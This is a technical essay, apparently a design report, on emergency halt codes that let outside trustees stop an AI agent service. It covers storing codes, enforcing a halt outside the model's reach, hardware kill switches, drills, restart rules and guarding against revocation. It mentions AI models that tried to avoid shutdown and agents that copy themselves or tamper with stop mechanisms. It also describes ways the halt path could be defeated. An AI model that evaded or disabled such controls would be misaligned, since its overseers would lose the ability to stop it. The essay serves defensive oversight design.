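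Short codes also need salts. Without them, an intruder can hash each candidate once and compare the result with all five stored hashes, or with all 50,000 at a large hosting company. If every record has its own salt, the intruder has to repeat the search for each one. Salts also prevent the intruder from using a list of hashes prepared before stealing the table. A 128-bit code doesn't need a salt, because nobody can search all the possibilities even once.

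Salts and slow hashes also slow down the server's own check. The halt page doesn't ask who is submitting the code, so the server would have to repeat the slow calculation with every stored salt. If each calculation took a tenth of a second, checking five records would take half a second, but checking 50,000 would take 83 minutes. To avoid this, the trustee would have to type a public identifier, such as HC-0017, so that the server could find the right record first. With long codes and an unsalted fast hash, the server can hash the code once and look up the result in an index, however many records there are.

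A slow hash might still be worthwhile when trustees generate their own codes, in case someone picks a memorable one. The program the operator gives them could apply the slow hash before sending anything. This wouldn't protect a code that is just a date of birth, because a century has fewer than 37,000 dates and one graphics card could try them all in about four seconds.

### What NIST requires

NIST has no rules for halt codes. The closest category in its standard by Temoshok and colleagues is the "look-up secret", which a service issues in advance and accepts only once. Recovery codes are a typical example. The service must hash all look-up secrets with an approved function and request them over an encrypted channel that authenticates the service.

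For secrets below 112 bits, the service must also give each secret its own salt of at least 32 bits, use a slow password-hashing scheme and limit failed attempts. OWASP, which publishes web-security standards, uses the same threshold. A 128-bit halt code is above it, so these additional rules do not apply when the service stores the code as an unsalted SHA-256 hash.

Look-up secrets can still be as short as six decimal digits, which is just under 20 bits. The previous revision allowed 20 bits, according to NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*. A thief with the table could find a six-digit code in under two minutes even if the service used bcrypt at cost 10. Codes this short are reasonable as a second step after a password, but a poor choice for stopping a service on their own.

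### Keyed hashing

In keyed hashing, the server mixes a secret key into every hash. An intruder who has the hashes but not the key can't test guesses, even for a short code. Temoshok and colleagues recommend keyed hashing as an extra step for passwords. They require the service to store the key separately from the hashes and advise keeping it in protected hardware.

The server then needs K to check a code, so K has to be available in the emergency. If K is in a cloud key store that the server reaches through the operator's login system, the halt codes depend on the central login they are meant to avoid, and a login outage disables all five at once. All five also stop working if someone deletes K, or if a hardware module holding K fails without a backup.

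With 128-bit codes, keyed hashing adds nothing against guessing. It does make it harder to plant a false record, because an intruder without K can't calculate the right hash for a code of their own. But a dishonest trustee B who could edit the table might copy the hash from B's own record into A's, delete the original and halt the service in A's name. To prevent this, the server should include the identifier in the calculation:

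h_A = HMAC(K, identifier of A's record, c_A)

HMAC is the standard way to combine a key with a hash function. B's hash would now fail in A's record because their identifiers differ. An operator that wants this protection should probably keep a copy of K on each halt server and accept that an intruder who fully controls one of those servers will get K.

### Reading the table and changing it

Someone who can only read the table can't work out a valid code. But if the records include the trustees' names, that person learns whom to trick or threaten. The operator can reduce this risk by putting only labels in the table and keeping the list of names elsewhere.

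Hashing doesn't protect against someone who can change the table of hashes, because they could replace trustee A's hash with the hash of their own code. Someone with that much access could probably stop the service more directly, so the main reason to do this would be to make the log falsely attribute the shutdown to A.

Deleting the records is the more dangerous attack. It takes seconds and requires no knowledge of cryptography. The service carries on as normal, so the trustees may discover the damage only when they need their codes. Changing every status to "used" has the same effect and looks less suspicious. Keyed hashing doesn't prevent either attack, since the intruder never has to calculate a hash.

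The records, like the checking itself, should therefore be kept out of reach of the operator's ordinary administrator accounts. Adding or replacing a code could require two people. The yearly test from the previous section would reveal a missing or altered record, but possibly many months late, so the operator should also have a faster way to detect changes.

The operator can cause similar damage by accident if it restores the database from last month's backup, because codes used or revoked since then become active again. After any restoration, somebody has to compare the records with the log before the halt page goes back into service.

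### Rate limits that don't lock trustees out

The codes are too long to guess, but the halt page still needs a rate limit because an attacker can flood it with requests and stop a trustee from getting through.

Temoshok and colleagues list several ways to slow attackers without locking out the real user, but they designed them for ordinary logins. One is a puzzle that distinguishes people from programs. Some people struggle to solve these puzzles, which often come from another company's servers that could be down. Another is a waiting time that grows from 30 seconds to as much as an hour, which is far too long in an emergency. A third is a check for unusual behaviour, such as a login from a new place at an odd time. This check would flag a trustee who opens the halt page for the first time at 3 a.m. on a borrowed phone.

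A better rule is to limit each network address separately, for example to ten attempts a minute, which is enough for A even with several typing errors. An attacker with 100,000 hijacked computers could still send almost 17,000 attempts a second, but a server can calculate that many fast hashes. With a slow hash that takes a tenth of a second, that rate would keep about 1,700 processor cores busy, even if every attempt included an identifier. Offices and mobile networks often share one address among many users, so the server should put excess requests in a slower queue instead of refusing them.

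A large enough flood of traffic can fill the network connection before any request reaches the server. A second halt page at a different hosting company would help. So would a staffed telephone line, although a trustee who read a code aloud would not be using the encrypted channel that NIST requires.

Locks can shut out trustees as well as attackers. *A One-Time Password System* (Haller, Metz and colleagues, 1998), an internet standard for logins, describes an attacker who overhears most of a one-time password, guesses the rest and submits it before the user has finished. One defence is to allow only one login attempt at a time. But an attacker could then block the user by starting an attempt and leaving it open, so the standard calls for a timeout. The Cambridge computer scientist Kuhn solved the problem differently for his printed password lists, by requiring three passwords from anyone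 who logs in during another attempt.

The halt page needs neither defence, because an attacker who won this race would only halt the service that A was about to halt. The page should lock a record only after validating a code, and only while changing the status.

### Hash chains

A hash chain gives A many single-use codes while the server stores only one value. Leslie Lamport proposed it in 1981, and Haller and colleagues based their standard on it. Suppose A starts with a secret s and hashes it 100 times. Writing H^100(s) for the result, the scheme works as follows:

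1. The server stores H^100(s).
2. For the first halt, A submits H^99(s). The server hashes it once, gets H^100(s) and accepts it.
3. The server replaces the stored value with H^99(s).
4. For the next halt, A submits H^98(s), and so on.

Anyone who sees one code would have to run the hash function backwards to find the next. After 100 halts the chain runs out and A has to start a new one. Unlike the basic design, the chain lets A stop the service again if the administrator restarts it too soon.

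However, the codes work only in order, and a thief who copies a later code can calculate all the earlier ones. It would be simpler to print ten independent codes on A's sheet and store their hashes, which take up only 320 bytes. An operator that did want a chain should not copy the 1998 standard exactly, because it shortens every password to 64 bits and requires all systems to support MD5, an old and very fast hash function. At the MD5 speed reported by Tom's Hardware, a thousand gaming graphics cards could try all 64-bit values in about a day.

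### Signatures and shared keys

With public-key signatures, A signs a halt order with a private key, as the holder of Optimism's deputy key does, and the server stores only the matching public key. The order includes a fresh random number from the server, so nobody can record the order and send it again later. According to NIST, a service has to protect public keys only against modification, so a thief who reads the table gains nothing. An intruder who can write to the table can still replace A's public key, just as they could replace a stored hash.

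Signatures are technically better than halt codes in most respects. A can halt the service repeatedly, and no employee of the operator sees the secret, which makes it easier to establish who ordered a halt. But A needs a working device with the right software, and can't produce a signature by hand or over the telephone. A could sign one halt order in advance and print it, but a typical 64-byte signature takes 103 characters in Base32, almost four times as many as a halt code, though a square barcode would avoid the typing. Anyone who found the printed order could use it, so it would be a bearer credential, like a halt code.

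Shared-key schemes are less suitable. Cloud providers commonly use them to authenticate requests from programs. The customer and the provider hold the same key, the customer's program uses it to calculate a tag for each request, and the provider repeats the calculation to check the tag. Apps that display a new six-digit password every 30 seconds also use a shared key. The key never crosses the network after the initial setup, which is an advantage over a halt code.

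But the server needs the key itself to repeat the calculation and can't use a hash of it, so NIST requires services that check such passwords to restrict access to the stored keys. Encrypting the keys on disk gives only partial protection, because the server has to decrypt a key whenever it checks a request. An intruder who obtained the five usable keys could halt the service in any trustee's name.

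## From an accepted code to a stopped system

When the halt page shows "Halt accepted", the server has changed two entries in a database, and the agents are still running. Stopping the agents takes several more steps, some on machines the operator doesn't own.

Suppose the service in the running example has five parts. A scheduler hands out tasks. Worker machines run the agents, which are programs that repeatedly query an AI model for the next step and then carry it out. Model servers run the model. A gateway carries all traffic between the agents and the outside world. The halt server, which checks the codes and stores the latch, is separate from the other four.

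### The halt path

Once the halt server has set the latch, the halt proceeds like this:

1. The gateway stops carrying the agents' traffic.
2. The scheduler hands out no more tasks.
3. The model servers reject the agents' requests.
4. The software that manages the worker machines ends every agent, along with every program that an agent started.
5. Outside services cancel the agents' credentials and, where they can, the work they have already accepted.
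6. The halt server checks that each part has stopped and repeats the order to any part that hasn't.

Most of these steps can run at the same time, but the gateway should close as early as possible. An agent with no route to the outside can do little harm to other companies while the slower steps finish.

Each part has to read the latch before every action. A worker that read it only at start-up and stored the result would keep running after a later halt. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber-security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes the same flaw in permission checks. In its example, a customer-support agent keeps relying on stored approvals after an attacker has taken over one of its components, and the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Software that replaces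 failed machines also has to read the latch before every action.

Ending an agent doesn't always end what it was doing. The agent may have created sub-agents, or started a script that deletes ten thousand files and runs without further input from the model. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of agents, comparing it regularly with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any that aren't in it. During a halt, the operator could use the registry as a list of agents to end, and the gateway would already be blocking any that aren't listed.

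Credentials can outlast the agents too. Many services issue access tokens that stay valid until a fixed time, and other companies' systems may accept them without checking with the issuer again. If a token lasts an hour, anyone who has copied it can use it for up to an hour after the halt. It is better for the gateway to add the credentials to each outgoing request, so that the agents never hold them and closing the gateway puts them out of reach at once.

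The hardest work to stop is work that an agent has already handed to someone else. By the time A types in the code, an agent may have rented computers from a cloud company, scheduled a payment or given a task to another company's agent, and all of this continues without the operator's machines. Cancelling it requires valid credentials, which the halt has just removed. The operator therefore needs separate cleanup accounts that its staff can use but its agents can't. Even those may not help if an agent has copied itself elsewhere. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, shutting down AI systems inside data centres is relatively straightforward, but tracking down rogue systems could be "effectively impossible".

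### The NCSC's advice

On 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unapproved actions, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on running agents. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that an operator should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt its agents immediately. According to the NCSC, ending the AI process may not be enough, so the operator should also be able to quickly restrict network access (the first step above) and cut the link between the agents and the model (the third).

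Other parts of the advice would make a halt easier. Each agent should have its own identity and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime, and a proxy can add credentials to requests without revealing them to the agent. For riskier uses, the NCSC wants real-time monitoring and named people or groups responsible for what the agents do. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also recommends running the agents, the model and the supporting infrastructure separately where possible. Operators may be unable to disconnect an agent from its model if both run on the same machine.

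The NCSC intends to replace this provisional advice with formal guidance. Neither report mentions giving anyone outside the organisation the power to halt its agents, so giving a trustee a halt code would apparently go beyond what the NCSC asks for.

### Grades of stop

"Stop" can mean several things, and an operator has to decide which of them a halt code triggers.

| Grade | What the operator does | What can continue |
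|---|---|---|
| No new work | Stops handing out tasks | Current tasks, possibly for hours |
| Suspend | Freezes the agents in memory and closes the gateway | Work that outside services have accepted |
| Revoke credentials | Cancels the agents' access to other systems | Computation and damage inside the service |
| Cut power | Switches the worker machines off | Work that outside services have accepted |

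Stopping new work is the gentlest grade and suits maintenance, but it is a poor response to an agent that is attacking someone. Cutting power is the most certain way to stop a machine, but it destroys whatever was in its memory, which investigators would probably want. It also stops any other customer's work on the same machine. An operator that rents its machines can't cut the power itself, but the cloud provider can suspend the operator's account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists such suspensions among the controls already in use. Suspension doesn't stop machines the operator keeps on its own premises.

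For most agent services, a halt code should suspend the agents and revoke their credentials, and the halt server should cut power to any worker that fails to respond. The person entering the code shouldn't have to choose a grade of shutdown during an emergency. The administrator can move to a harsher grade later.

The right grade also depends on the system's safe state, meaning a condition in which it can remain indefinitely, unattended, without doing further harm. An agent that answers questions is safe when it is off. An agent that stops after moving half of a company's records to a new database may leave both databases unusable, so the programmer should divide the job into steps that are safe to stop between. For an agent that controls a chemical plant, switching off could be the most dangerous option, so the halt should hand the plant over to a simpler controller.

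The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and refer the matter to a person when they are uncertain. It also recommends designing agents to keep some functions running when others fail. Partial operation makes sense when a component breaks, but after a halt the operator should keep only the functions it approved in advance, such as a page showing customers that the service is down.

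### Facebook's outage and the need for a separate path

On 4 October 2021 Facebook's services went offline around the world. *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021) attributes this to a command issued during routine maintenance, which was meant to assess the capacity of the network between the company's data centres but disconnected all the data centres instead. An audit tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug.

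The outage then spread to Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. The company had set these servers to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, since that normally indicated an unhealthy connection. This time they all lost contact and withdrew, although they were still working.

The engineers couldn't reach the data centres through the normal network. The out-of-band network, a separate backup connection, was also down, and many of their investigation tools didn't work without DNS. The company had to send engineers to the buildings, where physical security slowed them down.

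This is indirect evidence about halt codes, because Facebook's engineers were trying to restore a service, not stop one. But in a similar outage at an AI company, agents inside a data centre might keep running while nobody outside could reach them. Facebook's experience also shows that a second route isn't enough if one failure can disable both.

The halt page should have its own domain name, DNS provider and hosting company, and should work without the staff login. The halt server behind it needs its own connection to the workers, because if its orders travel through the gateway, closing the gateway will block any later ones. An operator can look for such mistakes by switching off each component of a test system in turn and checking whether a code still works.

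Facebook concluded that better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That tradeoff seems reasonable for access that lets engineers change anything. A halt path can be much easier to reach, because an intruder who uses it can only stop the service.

### Stop signals and continued permission

In the design described so far, the halt server sends an order to stop. Alternatively, each worker can run only while it keeps receiving permission from the halt server, which stops the service by withholding that permission. Engineers sometimes call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to hold down. If messages get lost, a worker that waits for a stop order can miss it and keep running, while a worker that needs permission can halt when no one ordered a stop.

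Suppose each worker's permission lasts 60 seconds and the worker asks for a new one every 10 seconds. If the halt order never arrives, the worker still stops within 60 seconds of its last renewal. In normal operation, a worker halts by mistake only if five requests in a row fail. If each request had an independent 1% chance of failing, the probability of five failures would be

0.01^5 = 10^-10

A hundred workers make about 315 million requests a year, so if failures were independent, one worker would halt by mistake about once in 30 years. Real failures aren't independent, and a network outage of more than a minute would halt all hundred workers at once, much as Facebook's DNS servers all withdrew together. The length of the permission, L, is both the longest that an unreachable agent can keep running and the shortest outage that is certain to stop a healthy service. Shortening L therefore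 stops an unreachable agent sooner, but it also means that shorter outages are certain to stop a healthy service.

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* builds continued permission into the chip. He chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each of the chip's thousands of security blocks controls a small but essential piece of its logic, and works as follows:

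1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to an authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls.

Restarting the chip doesn't bypass the control, because the allowance starts at zero. Old licences don't work either, since the block generates a new random number each time.

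Petrie suggests licences lasting days, to give the chips' owner time to repair a broken connection. That length suits the main threat he considers, someone secretly using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. It would be far too slow for trustee A, since a chip with a full allowance could run a dangerous agent for days after the authoriser refused to renew its licence. The authoriser's keys are also a weak point. A thief could use them to issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroys every copy, the chips never work again. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys.

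The paper estimates that 10,000 blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. This supports the claim that the blocks would fit, but the paper reports no prototype to show how well they would resist an attack.

An agent service can use both methods. The halt server sends a stop signal, which normally takes effect within seconds, and also withholds further permission in case the signal gets lost.

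### Enforcement outside the model's reach

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) cites tests in which AI models tried to avoid being shut down. The software that checks codes and the controls that enforce a halt should therefore be where the model can't alter them.

In the running example, this means the agents' accounts have no permissions on the halt server, the latch or the gateway's settings. An agent with full control of its worker machine could change any software there, including a program meant to stop it, so the operator should enforce the halt from outside that machine. This could be done at a network switch or in the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. The halt server should also check whether the agent's process still exists and whether any traffic is still leaving the machine, rather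 than rely on the agent's own report that it has stopped.

A commercial product already moves part of this onto separate hardware. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the chip company NVIDIA launched a platform in September 2026 that confines each agent to a sandbox (a restricted environment) and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave it.

Forzani's kill switch is a circuit inside the AI chip. It checks data on its way to memory for a trigger message from the trusted monitor, and this check is invisible to both the operating system and the model. The circuit verifies the message with a stored secret key, and a valid trigger disables the chip's computation or slows it down. Forzani wrote the design in the form engineers use to simulate and manufacture circuits, for two graphics processors called TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed in simulation that it accepted valid messages and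 rejected repeated ones. Authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds on a chip running at one gigahertz. The simulation is good evidence that the logic works, but the circuit has not yet been tested against an attacker with a real chip.

Trustee A would type the halt code as before, and the halt server, acting as the trusted monitor, would send this trigger message. Forzani's switch has "toggle semantics", which presumably means that a second valid trigger turns the chip back on. If A and B both halted the service within a minute, B would undo A's halt. A halt order should instead set the latch to "halted", whatever its current state.

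Ma and Forzani studied slowing a chip down instead of switching it off, partly because a full shutdown also interrupts harmless work on the same chip. They simulated an Nvidia A100 running typical language-model calculations. Cutting a shared memory cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80% while the model was processing its input, but had almost no effect while it produced output. Making the cache eight times slower had the opposite pattern, with an 80% loss during output. The chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles, well under a millisecond.

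Slowing the agents to a fifth of their speed would be a sensible response to an unclear alarm, because it would give people time to investigate. It wouldn't make a dangerous agent safe, because deleting a database may take only one command. Once a trustee has used a code, the operator should therefore stop the agents completely.

None of these chip designs is a practical choice for an operator in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls enforcement built into hardware "largely theoretical", and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates its technological readiness as low. The same paper rates the readiness of data-centre controls as high, meaning that no technological obstacle remains. For now, network equipment, hypervisors and power controllers are better places to enforce a halt.

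### How long a halt takes

Nobody appears to have timed a trustee using a halt code. The table below roughly estimates the time trustee A would need. All the figures are assumptions, and the hour in the third column applies if the code is in an office safe an hour away.

| Step | Good night | Bad night |
|---|---|---|
| A notices trouble and tries to reach the administrator | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
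| A fetches the code | 1 minute | 60 minutes |
| A opens the halt page and types the code | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| The server checks the code and sets the latch | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| The gateway closes | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| The last process on the workers ends | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Total | About 7 minutes | About 86 minutes |

On the bad night, one worker never receives the stop signal and runs until its 60-second permission expires, but the machines still take up less than 3% of the total time in both cases. Shortening that permission to ten seconds would save much less time than persuading A to keep the code at home.

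If the service runs 200 agents and each acts once every five seconds, they take about 17,000 actions before the gateway closes on the good night and about 205,000 on the bad one. A could save up to 20 minutes on the bad night by setting off for the safe while still trying to phone the administrator. The operator's own alarms could also slow or suspend the agents automatically, with the trustee as a backup if they fail.

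The budget starts when A notices the trouble, which may be days after it began, as OpenAI's delay in tracing the Hugging Face intrusion suggests. It ends when the last process on the operator's machines stops, though work at other companies may continue for longer.

### Drills

A trustee can check a paper copy against the stored hash without contacting the halt page, but this doesn't show that the code would stop anything. Submitting the real code in a "test mode" is a bad way to find out, because it exposes the code and A then needs a new one. An engineer could also forget to switch test mode off, and the next real halt would then do nothing.

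A safer approach is to give each trustee a second code for drills. The server treats this code exactly like a halt code, except that it sets a separate latch that controls only a small group of test agents. Those agents run the same software on the same kind of machine as the others, and the drill really stops them. The operator can then measure how long each step took and check from outside that the agents' traffic ended. A successful drill shows that the trustee can find the envelope and open the halt page, and that the stop order reaches a worker.

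A frightened trustee might type the drill code in a real emergency, so the page should display a message that the service is still running and that stopping it requires the other code. Printing "DRILL" beside the code on A's sheet would help too.

Stopping a few test agents doesn't show that the operator can stop two hundred at once, or start them again. To test that, the operator has to halt the whole service occasionally, preferably at a quiet time and after warning its customers. Facebook runs "storm" drills in which it takes a service, a data centre or an entire region offline. It credited these drills with giving its engineers the confidence to restart everything after the 2021 outage, and the services came back without another system-wide failure. However, it had never rehearsed losing the network between its data centres. An operator should also rehearse with the login system down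 and the administrator unreachable, because halt codes are meant for those conditions.

According to Turner, the NCSC suggests running experiments with agents during office hours at first, when more people can watch. It is sensible to hold the first drill during office hours too, but at least one later drill should wake a trustee at night.

### Who may restart the service

One trustee can halt the service alone because waiting for a second opinion might allow more damage. After the halt, the people deciding on a restart normally have time to meet and examine the logs. Customers lose some hours of service in a false halt, but a restart with the fault still in place resumes the damage.

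They should also be different people from those who can halt. If A's code could clear the latch as well as set it, anyone who stole the code could undo a genuine halt. If the administrator could clear the latch alone, an administrator who disagreed with A, or an intruder using the administrator's account, could restart the service within a minute. Break-glass accounts, which are emergency accounts that bypass the normal login, should not be able to clear the latch either.

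In the running example, a restart might need the administrator and any two of the five trustees, so the trustees could block it only if four of them refused or were unreachable. Requiring all five would be a mistake, because one missing or stubborn trustee could keep the service off indefinitely, and a dishonest one could demand money for agreeing. For a service that hospitals rely on, finding even two trustees at night may take too long, so the operator might let a backup system run with fewer functions while the trustees decide.

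The trustees don't need to understand the software in detail, but they should ask what caused the emergency, what has changed since and whether all the agents' old credentials are invalid. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent so the operator can return to one known to behave well. If nobody has found the cause, going back to last month's version is reasonable, provided the cause isn't older than that.

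The restart should be gradual. During Facebook's outage, individual data centres' power use fell by tens of megawatts, and the company feared that switching everything on together would overload its electrical systems and cause new crashes. An agent service is probably much smaller, but starting with only a few agents also lets people watch what they do. Before restarting, the operator should empty the task queue, because the task that caused the emergency may still be in it.

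## Revoking, replacing and expiring codes

After a halt, trustee A's code cannot be used again, and the operator has to decide whether to issue another. Most codes will go unused until the trustee loses the envelope, changes jobs or dies, so the operator also needs a way to cancel unused codes. That power is also the easiest way to defeat the arrangement, because an administrator who can cancel one code in a few seconds can probably cancel five.

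### The states of a code

Each code's record has a status, and the server should permit only certain changes to it.

| State | Meaning | Can change to |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The server has the hash, but the trustee hasn't checked the copy | Confirmed, revoked |
| Confirmed | The trustee has typed the code back in correctly | Live, revoked |
| Live | Presenting the code stops the service | Suspended, used, revoked, expired |
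| Suspended | The halt page refuses the code for now | Live, revoked, expired |
| Used | The code has stopped the service | Nothing |
| Revoked | The operator has cancelled the code | Nothing |
| Expired | The code has passed its last valid date | Nothing |

A's example record showed the "live" status as "Active". The confirmed state gives the operator time to copy the new hash to every halt server before A relies on the code.

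The last three states are final. If the operator revokes a code by mistake, it should issue a new one, because somebody may have copied the old one in the meantime. Suspension is for doubtful cases. If A finds the missing envelope behind a desk with its seal intact, the operator can make the code live again. NIST's *Key states* also includes a suspended state for cryptographic keys, separate from the compromised state. Under NIST's login standard, a user can reactivate a suspended credential after logging in with another. A has no other credential, so before reactivating the code, the operator would have to meet A or call a number it recorded when it issued the code.

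### Reasons to revoke

Loss and suspected theft are urgent reasons to revoke a code. Departure is usually routine, as when a trustee retires or leaves the law firm that holds the code. The urgency of misuse is harder to judge. If a trustee halts the service out of spite, the code is already used up and the operator only has to decide whether to issue that trustee another. If a trustee threatens to halt the service unless the operator pays, the code still works and the operator needs to disable it quickly.

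NIST considers it usually worse to leave a compromised credential valid than to cancel a good one by mistake. This is true of a single halt code as long as the other trustees still have theirs, because losing one code does little harm, but cancelling the last few by mistake could be disastrous. If each trustee has an independent 73% chance of finding the code within ten minutes, as assumed earlier, the chance that nobody can halt the service in that time is about 1 in 700 with five live codes, 1 in 190 with four and 1 in 14 with two. If no codes are live, nobody can halt it.

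Organisations are often slow to revoke credentials even after learning of a leak. The best evidence concerns API keys, which are secrets that programs use to log in to other companies' services. For *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) examined about ten million websites and found 1,748 working keys in pages that anyone could read. The keys had been public for 12 months on average. The researchers then emailed the owners. Of 1,175 keys that worked on the first day, 865 still worked two weeks later and 660 after 172 days.

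The owners were better at taking the keys off their websites, where exposures fell by half in the first two weeks. But removing a key from a page doesn't help if someone has already copied it. A trustee could easily make the same mistake by deleting a photograph of a halt code from a cloud album without revoking the code.

These figures probably exaggerate how long a leaked halt code would stay live. The sample contains only keys that still worked in September 2025, not those that owners had already revoked. Revoking an API key can also break software that uses it every day, whereas nothing breaks when an operator revokes a halt code. But some of the delay had nothing to do with software. About 14 of the people who replied to the researchers already knew about the exposure. NIST recommends that organisations set a time limit for dealing with compromised credentials, and an hour seems reasonable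 for a halt code.

### Replacing a code

If A needs a new code only because the old sheet is hard to read, the safest order is:

1. The server generates a new code, and A confirms the copy.
2. The operator sends the new hash to every halt server and waits for each to acknowledge it.
3. The new code becomes live, so A briefly has two.
4. The operator revokes the old code on every server.
5. A destroys the old sheet.

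If the process stops halfway, A has two working codes, which does little harm. Revoking first could leave A with none. NIST recommends the same order for login credentials that are about to expire, where the service cancels the old credential after the user has successfully used the new one. A can't test a halt code by using it without stopping the service, so the confirmation and a later drill have to replace that test. The last step matters because A might otherwise pick up the wrong sheet in an emergency.

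After a theft, the operator should suspend the old code first, even though trustee A then has no code until the next meeting or letter. The other four trustees can cover for A for those few days. When A retires, there is no such hurry, so the replacement trustee's code can go live before A's ends, and the service has six live codes for a day or two.

### When the servers disagree

An operator with several halt servers has to revoke a code on all of them, because any server that hasn't received the change will still accept the code. Large cloud companies have the same problem. Leon, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, describes tests by the security vendor Aikido, which deleted a Google API key and then used it to send three to five requests a second until none succeeded. In ten trials, the deleted key kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute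 after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

A success rate of 5% is little comfort when a thief needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance, 60 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

These are a vendor's measurements of one company's keys, but Leon also found that Google can revoke other credentials much faster. Deleting a newer type of key took about a minute to take effect, and deleting a key for a service account (an account that a program uses) took about five seconds to take effect. A halt-code operator with three servers and five records should be able to revoke a code in a few seconds when its network works.

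The servers will sometimes lose contact with one another. Before accepting a code, each server should query the others about its status and wait at most two seconds for an answer. If none arrives, the server should use its own copy of the records, however old. A revoked code will then work only at a server that the others can't reach. Requiring a recent copy of the records would prevent this, but it would also disable the emergency stop during a network failure.

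### A code presented while its revocation is spreading

Suppose the administrator revokes A's code at 09:00:00. Servers 1 and 2 record the change within a second, but server 3 is disconnected. At 09:00:05 somebody presents the code at server 3, which accepts it and halts the service. When server 3 reconnects, it receives a revocation dated five seconds before the halt.

The halt should stand until the people with restart authority have reviewed it. If a late revocation cleared the latch automatically, an administrator could undo any halt by backdating a revocation.

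The choice is less obvious if the person goes to server 1, which has recorded the revocation and could either refuse the code or accept it anyway. Let q be the probability that there is a real emergency, F the cost of a false halt and M the cost of a missed one. Let u be the probability that no other trustee halts the service in time. Accepting costs (1 − q)F on average, and refusing costs q·u·M. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

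q > F / (F + u·M)

Suppose a missed halt is 20 times as bad as a false one. If four other trustees have live codes and there is a 10% chance that all four fail (u = 0.1), accepting the code is the better choice only when q is above one third. If nobody else has a live code, u is 1 and the threshold falls to about 5%.

The value of q depends heavily on who asked for the revocation. If A reported a theft yesterday, A knows the code no longer works, so the person presenting it is very likely the thief and the server should refuse. If the administrator revoked the code a minute ago without A's knowledge, A may well be responding to a real emergency. Refusing is still defensible if four other codes work, because A can telephone B, but not if the administrator has just revoked all five.

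### An administrator who revokes every code

An administrator might disable the trustees' codes before doing something the trustees would object to. People can also weaken an overseer by changing the rules that create it, as a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could do with the trust that elects some of the company's directors. An operator can limit the power to revoke codes in several ways, but all of them are inconvenient when somebody really has stolen a code.

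The easiest safeguard is to notify all five trustees of every suspension and revocation. The halt server should send the notices automatically so that the administrator can't forget or withhold them. NIST requires services to keep at least two contact addresses for each user, which is a sensible rule for trustees too. Notice barely hampers the response to a theft if the server disables the code first. Otherwise, a thief who reads A's email would know to hurry. But if all five codes have already stopped working when the notice arrives, the trustees learn only that they can no longer halt the system.

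Notice is more useful if the codes keep working for a while afterwards. US law requires a similar delay before the removal of inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. The president must give Congress detailed, case-specific reasons in writing at least 30 days before removing one (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In January 2025 President Trump fired 17 of them without doing so (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025). A federal judge agreed that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight who sued. CBS News reports that she saw no irreparable harm and noted that he could give proper notice and remove them again after 30 days.

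The comparison is loose because inspectors general can't shut down an agency, but it suggests that a written notice requirement may not be enough. The halt server itself should block revocation of the codes until the notice period ends. During that period, the trustees can ask for an explanation or, if they find good evidence of an emergency, halt the service.

The delay must also cover suspension, or the administrator could suspend the codes while the revocation is pending. Under rules set by Congress, the president must usually give 15 days' notice before suspending an inspector general from duty (Congressional Research Service, 2024). During the 30 days before a removal, the president can't suspend one without a specific finding about a threat to employees or the government's interests.

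Cloud companies already use delays, but usually for a different purpose. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes customers wait 7 to 30 days before it permanently deletes an encryption key. The key stops working as soon as the customer schedules the deletion, and the wait guards against losing it by mistake. A halt code, however, has to keep working throughout the delay, so a 72-hour delay would be a poor response to a burglary at A's home because it would give the thief three more days to use the code.

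One way to reduce this drawback is to let other people waive the delay. A glossary by the cryptocurrency company Spark, a weak source because Spark is a vendor, describes a wallet made by Loopring whose owner names "guardians" to help recover it. Adding a third or later guardian takes 72 hours unless most of the existing guardians also sign.

A minimum number of live codes is easier to enforce. AWS's Multi-party approval service, which makes a team approve sensitive operations, requires each team to have at least three members. A halt server could similarly refuse any revocation that leaves fewer than two live codes. However, if all five codes leak, this rule keeps two stolen ones live until the operator has replaced some of the others. The rule also wouldn't stop an administrator from replacing the trustees with friends, so the existing trustees should have to approve any new one.

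AWS also requires consent for removing overseers. An administrator needs a team's approval to change its members or its approval threshold, according to AWS's *Administrator tasks for Multi-party approval*. Deleting an active team also requires that team's approval, but deleting an inactive one doesn't, according to AWS's *Delete an approval team*. An operator that copies this exception shouldn't let the administrator decide which trustees count as inactive.

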